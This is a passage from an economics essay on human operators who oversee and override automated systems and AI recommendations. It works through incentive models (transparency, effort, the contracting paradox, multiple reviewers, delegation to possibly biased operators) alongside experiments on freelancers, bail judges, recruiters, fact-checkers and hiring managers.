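Most of these models are about people advising or copying other people. Scharfstein and Stein wrote about investment managers, Prendergast about supervisors and their staff, and Levy about decision-makers with human advisers. The operator's side of each model applies fairly well to machines, because an observer can judge a person for contradicting a recommendation whether it came from a human or a machine. The adviser's side applies less well, because Levy's advisers slant their advice when they expect the decision-maker to contradict it, whereas a machine's recommendations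 change only if its designers account for expected overrides. A machine may also have a measured error rate, which gives the manager a firmer basis for judging an override than for judging a disagreement between colleagues.

### Logs that record overrides but not outcomes

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that a manager can be worse off for seeing more of what an expert operator does. Observing the consequences of the expert's actions helps the manager, but observing the actions themselves can lead the expert to ignore useful information and act as an able expert would be expected to act.

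Prat's numerical example can be restated in terms of overrides. Suppose a system's recommendations are wrong in half of a set of hard cases. Half of the operators are skilled, meaning they spot every wrong recommendation but judge sound ones no better than chance. The rest guess every time, and no operator knows whether they are skilled.

Suppose the manager sees both the override and the outcome, and expects operators to act on their honest impressions. If an operator follows a wrong recommendation, the manager's estimate of the chance that the operator is skilled drops to zero. The estimate rises to two-thirds if the operator overrides a wrong recommendation, and stays at one half if the recommendation is sound, whether the operator follows or overrides it. Overriding never looks worse than following and sometimes looks better. All the operators therefore override every time, so they are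 right in only half of the cases and the manager learns nothing about who is skilled.

If the manager sees only whether the final decision was right, the manager's estimate is three-fifths after a right decision and two-fifths after a wrong one. Operators then do best by acting on their impressions, and five-eighths of their decisions are right.

The problem arises because one choice is much better evidence of skill than the other. If skill lay in recognising sound recommendations, operators would always follow the system instead. If skilled operators could also recognise at least three-quarters of the sound recommendations, the manager could watch the overrides without doing harm. Prat also points out that a principal is most tempted to look at the action afterwards when a promise not to look would be most valuable, so hiding overrides from the manager requires commitment.

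Prat then considers the case where the principal may not see the consequences. Only the fear of being proved wrong stops experts from choosing whatever makes them look able, so observing their actions becomes riskier the less often the principal sees consequences. A log that records overrides but not outcomes is therefore a poor basis for judging operators. An employer can still keep the log to help engineers find faults in the system, but using it in performance reviews is risky until someone has matched the overrides to their results.

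Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the effect of visible reliance on AI by hiring 450 US freelancers to categorise images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. An HR specialist evaluated the workers, which guided the choice of the 30% who would be offered the same job again at double pay. The specialist saw only the final accuracy of some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

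When the specialist could see their switching, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They were no better at choosing when to switch. All of them knew that the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task, so they had no stated reason to hide their reliance on the AI.

Their fear was justified. Almog later had returning workers rate one another and based each rater's pay only on the accuracy of the worker they were paired with. These raters penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their good track record didn't remove the effect.

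This is strong evidence that people override to look skilled, at least in short jobs where mistakes harm nobody. It also goes beyond Prat's warning about logs without outcomes, because the specialist always saw the workers' accuracy, yet the workers still made worse decisions when their reliance on the AI was visible.

### When nobody learns whether the override was needed

An override often prevents the outcome that would show whether it was justified. Suppose staff on the process line scrap the batch whenever an operator stops the line. If the controller was about to ruin the batch, the stop prevented a loss of 100. If the controller was right, the stop wasted 10. In both cases the record shows a stopped line and a scrapped batch, so the operator gets neither credit for a good stop nor blame for a needless one. When the operator misses an error, however, everybody can see the spoiled product.

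This missing counterfactual also keeps operators from learning how good the system is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision-maker who supervises a machine through a series of high-stakes choices, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The decision-maker starts out unsure whether the machine is the better judge and updates that belief as results arrive. But results arrive only when the decision-maker acts, so a patient who has no biopsy provides no evidence about whether the machine was right. Because the stakes are high, the decision-maker chooses what seems best for the current patient rather than experimenting.

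The decision-maker's belief about the machine thus affects which cases produce evidence, and that evidence shapes the belief. De Véricourt and Gurkan find that the decision-maker may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. The decision-maker may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, notes that someone can keep overriding a better machine without inherently mistrusting machines.

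A simpler case on the process line shows how overriding can keep an operator from learning. Suppose the line switches to a new material, and the operator doesn't know whether the controller handles it well, with 2% errors, or badly, with 20%. If the two seem equally likely, the expected error rate is 11%, above the 9.1% threshold, so the operator stops the line every time. Stopping reveals nothing about the controller, so a year later the operator will still think the two equally likely. If the controller in fact handles the material well, the principal loses an average of 9.8 per decision by stopping the line, compared with 2 by letting it run.

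An operator who starts with a 30% suspicion that the controller is bad expects 7.4% errors and lets the line run. Each good result lowers the suspicion a little, but an error raises it sharply, because a bad controller is ten times as likely to make one. After an error in any of the first ten decisions, the operator stops the line every time, and even a good controller has an 18% chance of making an error that early. The operator can get stuck distrusting a good controller but not trusting a bad one, because a bad controller's errors soon show up if the line runs.

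The operator could escape the trap by experimenting. Starting from even odds, three good results in a row would bring the expected error rate below the threshold. The first trial has an expected cost of 11, compared with 8.9 for another stop, but the extra 2.1 is small next to the 7.8 that the information could save on every later decision. But the operator who runs the trial takes the blame if it goes wrong, while most of the savings go to the employer. It may be easier for the employer to finish a sample of the stopped batches on test equipment and tell the operators what happened.

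### Bail judges before an election

Public scrutiny could reduce poor overrides by giving operators a reason to take care. In a study of judicial elections, Angelova and colleagues tested this by comparing bail judges who faced re-election in 2017 with those who did not, before and after the vote. Any change that affected all the judges, such as a rise in crime, should cancel out. According to the study's appendix, the sample covered 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019, before 55 judges, of whom 17 were up for re-election.

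The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released the defendant in 67% of those. When it recommended release, they released 88%. Releases against a recommendation to detain made up nearly three-fifths of all overrides, and these are the overrides that can publicly prove wrong. Judges seeking another term made fewer of them until the vote, but not afterward, and misconduct barely changed.

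The researchers conclude that this kind of scrutiny doesn't make judges use the algorithm more effectively. The temporary change in behaviour supports this conclusion, because judges who had learned something about risk would have had no reason to revert after the vote. The result for misconduct is weaker evidence. If releases in the detention cases fell by 10 percentage points, only 2% of all defendants would be affected. Even if half of them would have missed court or been arrested again, overall misconduct would fall by one percentage point, which is hard to detect with 17 judges.

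The study also bears on Weitzner's suggestion that judges may override algorithms partly to show their skill. That might help explain why most judges' overrides did worse than the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' earlier bail study. But if judges were trying to impress voters this way, they should have overridden more before an election, and they were less likely to override recommendations to detain. They may still have wanted to impress colleagues. Almog adds that an election raises both the public's attention and the judge's stake in the result, so this study can't show which of the two changed the decisions.

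For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts, two of them in counties where judges stood for re-election. Many said that public scrutiny made them worry about releasing someone who then committed a crime. There seemed to be no similar accountability for detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that might put them in the next day's edition. They cited risk scores when the scores gave them political cover and otherwise set them aside. This selective use may help explain why the review *Man and machine* (2026) finds that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

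Voters can punish only the mistakes they see, so more scrutiny of the same kind will mainly discourage releases. To balance that pressure, a court would also have to publish an estimate of needless detentions. Courts that assign cases to judges almost at random could make this estimate with the method of the earlier bail study, though it would be rough for any single judge.

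## Why operators stop checking, and why better automation makes it worse

An operator has to find out that something is wrong before overriding a system, and others can't easily see the effort this takes. On the process line, a full check lowers the operator's payoff by 0.5 and raises the employer's by an average of 2. An operator with no stake in the result therefore does best by approving every decision without checking it.

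An operator can also check more or less carefully. Let *e* be the share of the controller's errors that the operator catches, and let *e*²/2 be the effort this takes. Catching every error still takes 0.5, but catching half takes only 0.125, because the operator finds the easiest errors first. When the controller errs in 2% of decisions, catching another 1% of its errors saves the employer 0.02 and takes the operator at most 0.01 in effort. The full check is therefore still best for the two of them together.

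Suppose the employer uses *accuracy-based pay*, which depends only on whether final outputs are correct, and pays *R* for each correct decision. An operator who never checks already earns this reward 98% of the time. Checking raises that probability by 0.02*e*, so the operator chooses *e* to maximise 0.02*Re* − *e*²/2. The best choice is *e* = 0.02*R*, so with a reward of 25 the operator catches half of the errors.

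With an error rate of *p*, the best choice is *e* = *pR*, capped at 1. The middle columns of the table show what happens if the controller improves while the reward stays at 25.

| Controller's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through per 1,000 decisions | Reward needed to catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 0 | 12.5 |
| 2% | 50% | 10 | 25 |
| 1% | 25% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 0.2% | 5% | 1.9 | 250 |

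Better automation always weakens the operator's reason to check, but it makes the final results worse only at some error rates. When the controller's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, more errors get through because checking declines faster than the controller improves. Below 2%, further improvements reduce the number of errors that get through, even though the operator checks less and less.

The decline is sudden if the operator can only check fully or not at all. Take an operator who loses 30 for every missed error and for whom checking a decision costs 0.5. At an error rate of 1.7%, checking saves an average of 0.51 per decision, so the operator checks every one. At 1.6% it saves only 0.48, so the operator stops checking altogether, and the errors getting through jump from none to 16 per 1,000 decisions. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi find similar jumps in *Delegation and Verification under AI*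 (2026), where workers can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI and verify the result, or hand it over without verifying. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors may make very different choices. An employer who expects to notice a gradual decline in care may therefore get no warning.

### Does it help to give the operator the final say?

Some operators care which option is chosen, even if nobody pays them for accuracy. A truck driver, for example, may prefer a route through a friend's town. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask how hard such a person will work to find the best option when an AI is also looking for it, and whether the person or the AI should have the final say.

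In the model, the principal's favourite option is worth *B* to the principal and *βb* to the operator. The operator's favourite is worth *b* to the operator and *αB* to the principal. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean the two sides' interests are closer. The remaining options are bad enough that both sides would rather do nothing than choose blindly.

The operator makes an effort *e* at a cost of *g*(*e*), and learns what the options are worth with probability *e*. The AI learns this with probability *E* at no cost and proposes the principal's favourite. If the operator has the final say, the operator picks their own favourite after a successful search and otherwise accepts the AI's proposal, if it has one. The operator's expected payoff is then

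*eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*).

If the AI has the final say, the operator's search matters only when the AI finds nothing, and the expected payoff is

*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*).

The operator keeps working until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. Writing *g*′(*e*) for the cost of that extra effort gives the two first-order conditions:

- (1 − *βE*)*b* = *g*′(*e*) when the operator has the final say,
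- (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*) when the AI has the final say.

The left-hand side is what the operator gains from a successful search. An operator with the final say gets *b* instead of the *βEb* that the AI would have delivered on average. An operator without the final say gains *b* only when the AI finds nothing, which happens in a fraction 1 − *E* of cases. Since *β* is at most 1, the operator works at least as hard with the final say. In both cases a higher *E* reduces the gain, so effort falls as the AI improves.

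Whether this hurts the principal depends on how much the operator's effort was worth. The next table uses *B* = 10, *b* = 1, *α* = 0.8, *β* = 0.5 and *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2.

| Chance that the AI succeeds (*E*) | Effort if the operator decides | Principal's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
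| 1 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

An AI that succeeds 40% of the time leaves this principal worse off than having no AI. To be worth adopting, the AI has to succeed more than 80% of the time if the operator decides, or more than 75% of the time if the AI decides. A principal who has to use a mediocre AI might therefore prefer an even less reliable one, because the operator would work harder. But the principal always prefers a more reliable AI if the operator's choices have little value to the principal, or if the operator's effort doesn't respond much to the AI's reliability.

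Athey and colleagues also consider an AI that sometimes proposes options the operator especially dislikes. An operator with the final say will search harder to avoid having to accept them. The principal may therefore tolerate a biased AI, which the paper calls "antagonistic", if the bias harms the operator much more than the principal.

The case for a worse AI depends heavily on the operator having to choose an effort level before learning whether the AI has found anything. If the operator could wait to find out, the principal's payoff with the 40% AI in the table would rise to 8.4 when the operator decides and 8.8 when the AI decides, both higher than with no AI. A system that promptly reports its own failures would therefore avoid much of the problem. The process-line controller gives no such signal, because its wrong decisions look just like its right ones.

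Having the final say also motivates people to check only if they care which option is chosen. The operator on the process line can already override the system but gains nothing personally from a good batch, so that operator needs some other reason to check, such as pay.

### The contracting paradox

A reward of 25 per correct decision costs the employer far more than it saves. An operator who catches half of the errors produces correct decisions 99% of the time and so earns 24.75 per decision, for effort worth 0.125. The employer saves only 1 per decision, and would lose only 2 per decision with no operator. If the employer can pay only per correct decision, the best reward is zero. Once the controller's error rate falls to 0.2%, the employer would have to pay about 250 per decision to save 0.1.

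Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, even when a person and an AI together would produce the best results, a rational firm may delay adopting advanced AI, let the AI run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

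Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a worker's unobserved effort determines how likely the worker is to catch the error. The worker's pay can depend on which final outputs are correct and on chance, but it can't be negative.

Their Theorem 3.1 covers risk-neutral workers whose pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs. Keeping effort above any fixed level requires an average payment of at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on that level. A tenfold fall in errors thus makes the minimum payment ten times higher, as on the process line. Checking a random sample of outputs and paying for the correct ones doesn't help, because the worker still earns almost as much by accepting whatever the AI produces.

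Theorem 3.2 covers any pay rule that never pays less for more correct outputs, including bonuses for reaching a target. The average payment must be worth at least *C* log(1/*p*) to the worker. This minimum also grows without limit as the error rate *p* approaches zero, but far more slowly. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, log(1/*p*) rises by about 59%.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors at a known rate, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

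### How much of the paradox survives

Both theorems assume that pay never goes below zero. If the employer instead fines the operator 25 for each missed error, the operator has the same incentive to check as with a reward of 25 for each correct decision. The operator still catches half of the errors and pays an average fine of 0.25 per decision. Checking also takes effort worth 0.125 per decision, so the operator needs a wage of 0.375 to break even. The employer gets 0.25 of that back in fines, so the net cost is 0.125 per decision instead of 24.75.

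At an error rate of 0.2%, the fine would have to be 250. The average fine would still be 0.25 per decision, because the operator would miss only one error per 1,000 decisions on average. But the operator would earn 375 in wages for those 1,000 decisions, and in about a quarter of such runs would miss two or more errors and owe at least 500. The employer saves money this way only if the operator can bear fines that large.

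The theorems also hold effort fixed as errors become rarer, although less checking is then worthwhile. On the process line, catching every error is best only while the error rate is at least 1%. Below that, the best share to catch is 100*p*, which is 20% at an error rate of 0.2%. The earlier cut-off of 0.5% applied when the only choice was a full check or none. The reward needed for the best amount of checking is then 100 per correct decision, however rare errors become. No employer would pay that much, because at an error rate of 0.2% the best amount of checking produces a net benefit of only 0.02 per decision.

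In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a sensible person should spend checking an AI's drafts if they bear the full consequences of any mistake they miss. In his main example, a defect takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with later if nobody catches it. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are defective and less than a minute when 1% are. Below 0.85%, it is best not to check at all.

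In both the 10% and the 1% case, 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect. Until the AI is good enough to need no checking, improving it saves the checker time but doesn't improve the finished work. So a manager who sees people checking less can't conclude that they have become careless. But if the same checker bore only a tenth of the later cost, they would skip checking even when 10% of drafts were defective. The employer should worry about this second kind of decline, because it comes from the difference between the checker's costs and everyone else's.

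A better-designed bonus can also weaken the paradox. The proof of Theorem 3.2 requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate, but an employer who knows the error rate can adjust the rule. Suppose the employer pays nothing for individual decisions and a bonus of 41 for each batch of 50 decisions in which no error gets through. At an error rate of 2%, the operator's best choice is again to catch half of the errors. The operator earns the bonus for about 61% of batches, or an average of 0.5 per decision. This is less than the 1 per decision that the employer saves, so the arrangement is worthwhile.

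If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the employer can keep the average cost at 0.5 per decision by paying a bonus of 412 for each flawless batch of 500. If batches stayed at 50, the cost would rise tenfold, as in the simpler scheme. But an operator who sees spoiled product early in a long batch knows the bonus is lost and has no reason to check the rest.

Accuracy-based pay is also the same whether the operator or the automation got the output right. An employer who paid 25 for each error caught, instead of for each correct decision, would pay an average of only 0.25 per decision for the same effort. The employer would also have to penalise needless stops, because an operator could otherwise earn 0.5 per decision by stopping the line every time. This scheme requires the employer to find out whether each stop was justified, which is difficult when staff scrap the batch after every stop.

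The Wharton summary also suggests using systems whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose all of the controller's errors occur in a recognisable tenth of its decisions, such as those made just after a change of material. The overall error rate is still 2%, but within that tenth it is 20%. A reward of 5 for each correct decision in that group is enough to make the operator catch every error. Averaged over all decisions, the reward costs the employer 0.5 and prevents the entire loss of 2. An engineer choosing between two controllers with the same accuracy should therefore prefer the one whose errors are easier to anticipate.

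The paradox is a strong argument against relying on a small payment for every correct output to keep operators alert. It is a weaker argument against human checking in general, because it assumes that the employer can't fine operators, reward them for catching errors, adjust the bonus or direct their attention to the risky cases.

### Adding more reviewers

An employer who doubts that one operator is checking may add a second. But if each operator expects the other to check, both may skip the check. Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*.

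Suppose a full check costs 0.5, and that each reviewer personally gains 2 if somebody checks. One reviewer working alone will always check. With two or more, there is an equilibrium in which each skips the check with probability *x*. A reviewer who checks gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for certain. One who skips it gets 2 unless all the others skip it too. For *n* reviewers to be indifferent,

2 × (1 − *x*ⁿ⁻¹) = 1.5, which means *x*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.25.

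With two reviewers, each skips 25% of checks, and the chance that nobody checks is 6.25%. With three, each skips 50%, and that chance rises to 12.5%. It approaches 25% as more reviewers join. Two or three reviewers together average 1.5 checks per decision, so the employer gets more checking but less protection than from one reviewer.

Better automation makes this worse. The gain of 2 is the average loss from an unchecked decision when the controller errs 2% of the time. If the error rate falls to 1%, the gain falls to 1, and two reviewers each skip half of the checks. As a result, 25% of decisions go unchecked, four times as many as before. Although the controller makes half as many errors, the number that get through doubles, from 1.25 to 2.5 per 1,000 decisions.

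These figures assume that each reviewer bears the full loss. If three reviewers instead share a single stake of 2, each gains only about 0.67 from a check, and the chance that nobody checks is 65%.

In other equilibria, one reviewer always checks and the others never do. An employer can steer people towards one of these by naming who is responsible for each decision. A second reviewer is still useful if one person's check often misses errors, a case this example rules out. In that case, the second reviewer should have a separate reason to check, such as credit for errors the first one missed.

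### Recruiters and fact-checkers

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when the AI helping them is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI and knew roughly how accurate it was.

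The results below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. They combine the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each AI.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
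| Over 99% | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times they clicked to see more of an application, did not differ significantly. Recruiters with the 75% AI were only one percentage point more accurate, which could easily be chance. They did better on a finer scale that also counted their confidence, with a p-value of 0.05 to 0.06.

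The comparison with no AI fits the theory less well. In the models above, people should work hardest when they have no AI to fall back on. Yet recruiters with the 85% AI or the nearly perfect one spent about as long on each application as those working alone. Only those with the weakest AI spent longer. Perhaps knowing that a tool is unreliable makes people look more closely than they otherwise would.

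Recruiters with the 85% AI overrode about a quarter of its recommendations, and on balance this hurt their accuracy. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time, 11 points more than they managed. Even the recruiters whose instructions said that the AI was right more than 99% of the time overrode 15% of its recommendations. So "falling asleep" also isn't the best description of what went wrong. The experiment supports the claim that people spend less time when they have a better AI, but it is much weaker evidence that an employer should choose a worse one.

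*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied the same question with online fact-checkers. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance to win another $20. They spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certain to be true than on statements it rated as equally likely to be true or false.

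The second stage used new participants to compare several ways of combining people and AI. When people saw the AI's estimates, they put in less effort, and the average time per statement fell from 48 to 45 seconds. The information more than made up for this, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how accurate the participants' own judgement was, apart from what they learned from the AI. The reduced effort lowered that accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated as probably false.

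Participants were overconfident and relied too heavily on their own judgement. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their slight tendency to discount the AI. These estimates depend on a model of how people combine their own judgement with the AI's, but a simpler comparison also suggests that participants trusted themselves too much. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by just agreeing with it.

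In the best arrangement, the AI decided alone when it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, and people judged the rest. Accuracy rose to 74.9%, and people's average time per statement fell by more than half. Hiding the AI's estimates from people when they judged the remaining statements made almost no difference. For this task, leaving the AI's confident answers unchecked worked better than trying to keep people alert.

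Neither experiment tests the situation the contracting paradox describes, because the imperfect AIs made too many errors. GPT-4o would have been wrong about roughly 27% of the statements. With a payment of 35 cents per correct answer, a check that always found the error would have been worth about 9 cents per statement. At an error rate of 0.2%, the same check would be worth 0.07 cents. People who spend 40% less time when an AI *seems* certain might stop checking altogether if it had been right 500 times in a row, but these experiments don't show whether they would.

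### When the operator tries and still misses errors

So far, we have assumed that operators choose how many errors to catch. But someone who watches a screen for a rare fault tends to miss more as the hours pass, even if they are trying hard to find it.

An employer needs to know whether operators are choosing not to check carefully or are unable to catch more errors, because higher pay only helps with the first problem. Suppose an operator who makes every effort can catch only 60% of the controller's errors, because some are hard to see. At an error rate of 2%, a reward of 30 per correct decision gets the operator to that limit, and a larger reward has no further effect. Shorter shifts, a clearer display or a second instrument might raise the limit.

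A direct test would vary the pay for accuracy while keeping the task the same. If operators catch more errors when accuracy pays more, at least some of their inattention was a choice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the fact-checkers both adjusted their time to what they knew about the AI, which looks like a choice. But neither experiment varied the reward for accuracy, so they don't show how much of the inattention an employer could remove by paying more for it.

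Operators may also put in too little effort because they underestimate how often the system errs. Suppose an operator loses 100 for every missed error, as the employer does, but believes that the controller errs 0.2% of the time when the true rate is 2%. The operator will catch 20% of the errors instead of all of them, and the employer will lose an average of 1.6 per decision. The penalty is already right, so the employer should correct the operator's belief.

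Lijo tested this kind of mistake on AI reviewers, which checked figures in short briefs against company filings. When he told a reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Human reviewers may respond less sharply.

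It can take a lot of checking to find out how good a system is. To be 95% confident that the controller errs in fewer than 0.5% of decisions, an operator would have to check about 600 in a row without finding an error. An operator who has checked only 50 and found nothing wrong can't rule out an error rate of 5%.

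## How much discretion to allow an operator who may be biased

An operator who has checked a case may know something the system doesn't. A hiring manager learns things in an interview that no test measures, and a bail judge may hear that a defendant has just started treatment for an addiction. But the manager may simply like an applicant, and the judge may be prejudiced against a defendant. The principal sees the override but can't tell whether information or bias produced it.

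Economists call the question of how much freedom to give an operator who may be biased the *delegation problem*. In the standard version, which Bengt Holmström first analysed in the 1970s, the principal can't pay or fine the operator for particular choices and can only decide in advance which choices to permit. Permitting more choices lets operators use what they know, but it also makes it easier for them to act on their biases.

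### When the operator's information outweighs the bias

On the process line, the principal wants the operator to stop the line when the chance of an error is above 9.1%. An operator who expects extra blame of 100 for a missed error stops it when the chance is above 4.8%, so the two disagree when the chance is between those figures.

Suppose this operator sometimes notices a warning sign, such as an odd vibration, that the controller doesn't record. The controller still errs in 2% of decisions overall. The table compares a weak, a moderate and a strong sign.

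| Chance of error without the sign | Chance of error with the sign | How often the sign appears | What the operator does | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1 in 3 decisions | Never stops the line | 2.00 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 1 in 5 | Stops at the sign | 2.24 |
| 0% | 20% | 1 in 10 | Stops at the sign | 0.80 |

Without an operator, the principal would lose 2 per decision. The weak sign changes nothing, because the operator never acts on it. The moderate sign makes the operator better informed but leaves the principal worse off, because stopping the line at 8% has an expected loss of 9.2, compared with 8 for letting it run. Discretion helps the principal only with the strong sign, when the principal would also choose to stop the line.

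Suppose an operator must choose whether to act, and their private signal has two possible values. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves that handing over the decision then helps the principal only if one value would lead both of them to act and the other would lead both not to. A more biased operator's threshold for acting is further from the principal's, so the operator needs a more informative signal for delegation to be worthwhile.

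In Xu's model, the principal sees the system's prediction and then chooses whether to follow it or hand the case to the operator. A law that requires a human decision in every case removes that choice. Xu shows that for some predictions, handing over the case makes the decision worse, unless the principal and the operator share a threshold or the operator's information can be conclusive. In the second row of the table, keeping a human in the loop leaves the principal 0.24 worse off per decision.

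This result concerns only some predictions, so it doesn't show that human oversight does harm on average. Xu also treats Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as a requirement to delegate every decision. But Article 14 requires that somebody be able to override the system, which seems to leave an employer free to set conditions on when they do. Child protection services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, divide cases as Xu's model suggests. According to Xu, a report of maltreatment with a risk score above a certain level goes forward automatically, and a social worker decides the rest.

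### A floor on the average score

A principal can also ration overrides across a group of cases. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) studies a firm whose manager hires a fixed share of applicants. The firm and the manager both see each applicant's test result, but only the manager sees the interview. The firm cares only about quality, while the manager also has a personal bias for or against each applicant.

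Suppose a manager has to hire two of five applicants. "Quality" in the table is the quality an unbiased person would expect after seeing both the test and the interview. The firm sees only the test scores.

| Applicant | Test score | Quality | Manager's bias | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| D | 60 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
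| E | 50 | 45 | 50 | 95 |

D is an excellent applicant who tested badly, and E is a weak one whom the manager likes. The firm would want to hire A and D if it knew what the manager knows.

| Rule | Who gets hired | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| The two highest scores, no overrides | A and B | 77.5 |
| Full discretion | D and E | 67.5 |
| The manager may replace one of the top two | A and E | 65.0 |
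| Any two with an average score of at least 75 | A and D | 87.5 |

The floor works because the manager has to offset each low-scoring hire with a high-scoring one. Hiring D, who has a score of 60, forces the manager to hire A as well. Hiring E would require a partner with a score of 100, and no candidate has that score. A limit on the number of overrides does worse than full discretion in this example, because D and E each count as one override and the manager, who is allowed only one, uses it on E. An employer who caps how often operators may override an automated system has the same problem.

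The floor can also do worse than a ban. If D's true quality were 55 and the manager had a bias of 35 in D's favour, the manager would make the same choice, and average quality would be 70, compared with 77.5 under a ban and 50 under full discretion. The floor beats the ban on average if D is truly high quality in more than 43% of such cases.

For a large pool of applicants, Frankel finds that the best rule fixes the share the manager may accept at each test score. The firm sets these shares so that the last applicant accepted has the same expected quality at every score. If quality, test errors, interview impressions and biases all follow normal distributions, the share accepted at score *t* is

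Φ(*γt* − *c*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *γ* determines how steeply acceptance rises with the score, and *c* keeps the total number of hires fixed. Let *I* be the variance of the manager's quality estimates among applicants with the same score, and let *V* be the variance of the manager's biases. The best *γ* is then 1 + *V*/*I* times the one that the manager would produce with full discretion.

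Suppose *V* equals *I* and the firm hires half of the applicants. A manager left alone might accept 69% of those who score one standard deviation above the mean and 31% of those who score one below it. The firm should require 84% and 16%. It can get the same hires by requiring their average score to be at least 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, instead of the manager's preferred 0.36. As biases grow or interviews become less informative, the best rule approaches a ban on overrides.

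The firm may not know how biased or well informed a particular manager is. Under some further assumptions, the best rule is still a minimum average score, which managers with little information or little bias will choose to exceed. Frankel points out that the firm will then be tempted to raise the minimum for these managers, because even they put slightly too little weight on the test. If managers expected this, they would choose differently in the first place, so the firm has to commit to not changing the rule.

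In a 2019 draft, Frankel also simulated pools of 12 to 96 applicants in which a third were hired. Setting a minimum average score worked better than setting separate quotas for different score bands, and both captured much of the possible benefit.

The rule is better suited to hiring than to stopping a process line. It assumes that the number of acceptances is fixed and that the manager can compare applicants. An operator who sees decisions one at a time can't know whether a better use for an override will come later, and the number of stops a line needs varies from day to day. The model also assumes that the manager gets the interview information without effort. If getting it takes work, a strict floor reduces the manager's incentive to look for it.

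### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines how managers used full discretion at 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

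The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of the workers who had left did so within 99 days, even though the firms paid for several weeks of training. The test predicted how long workers stayed. Among those who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare hires with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed substantially longer.

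The researchers counted an *exception* whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. The data covered about 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the test scores of the applicants available. If managers had made exceptions only when they had good private information, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

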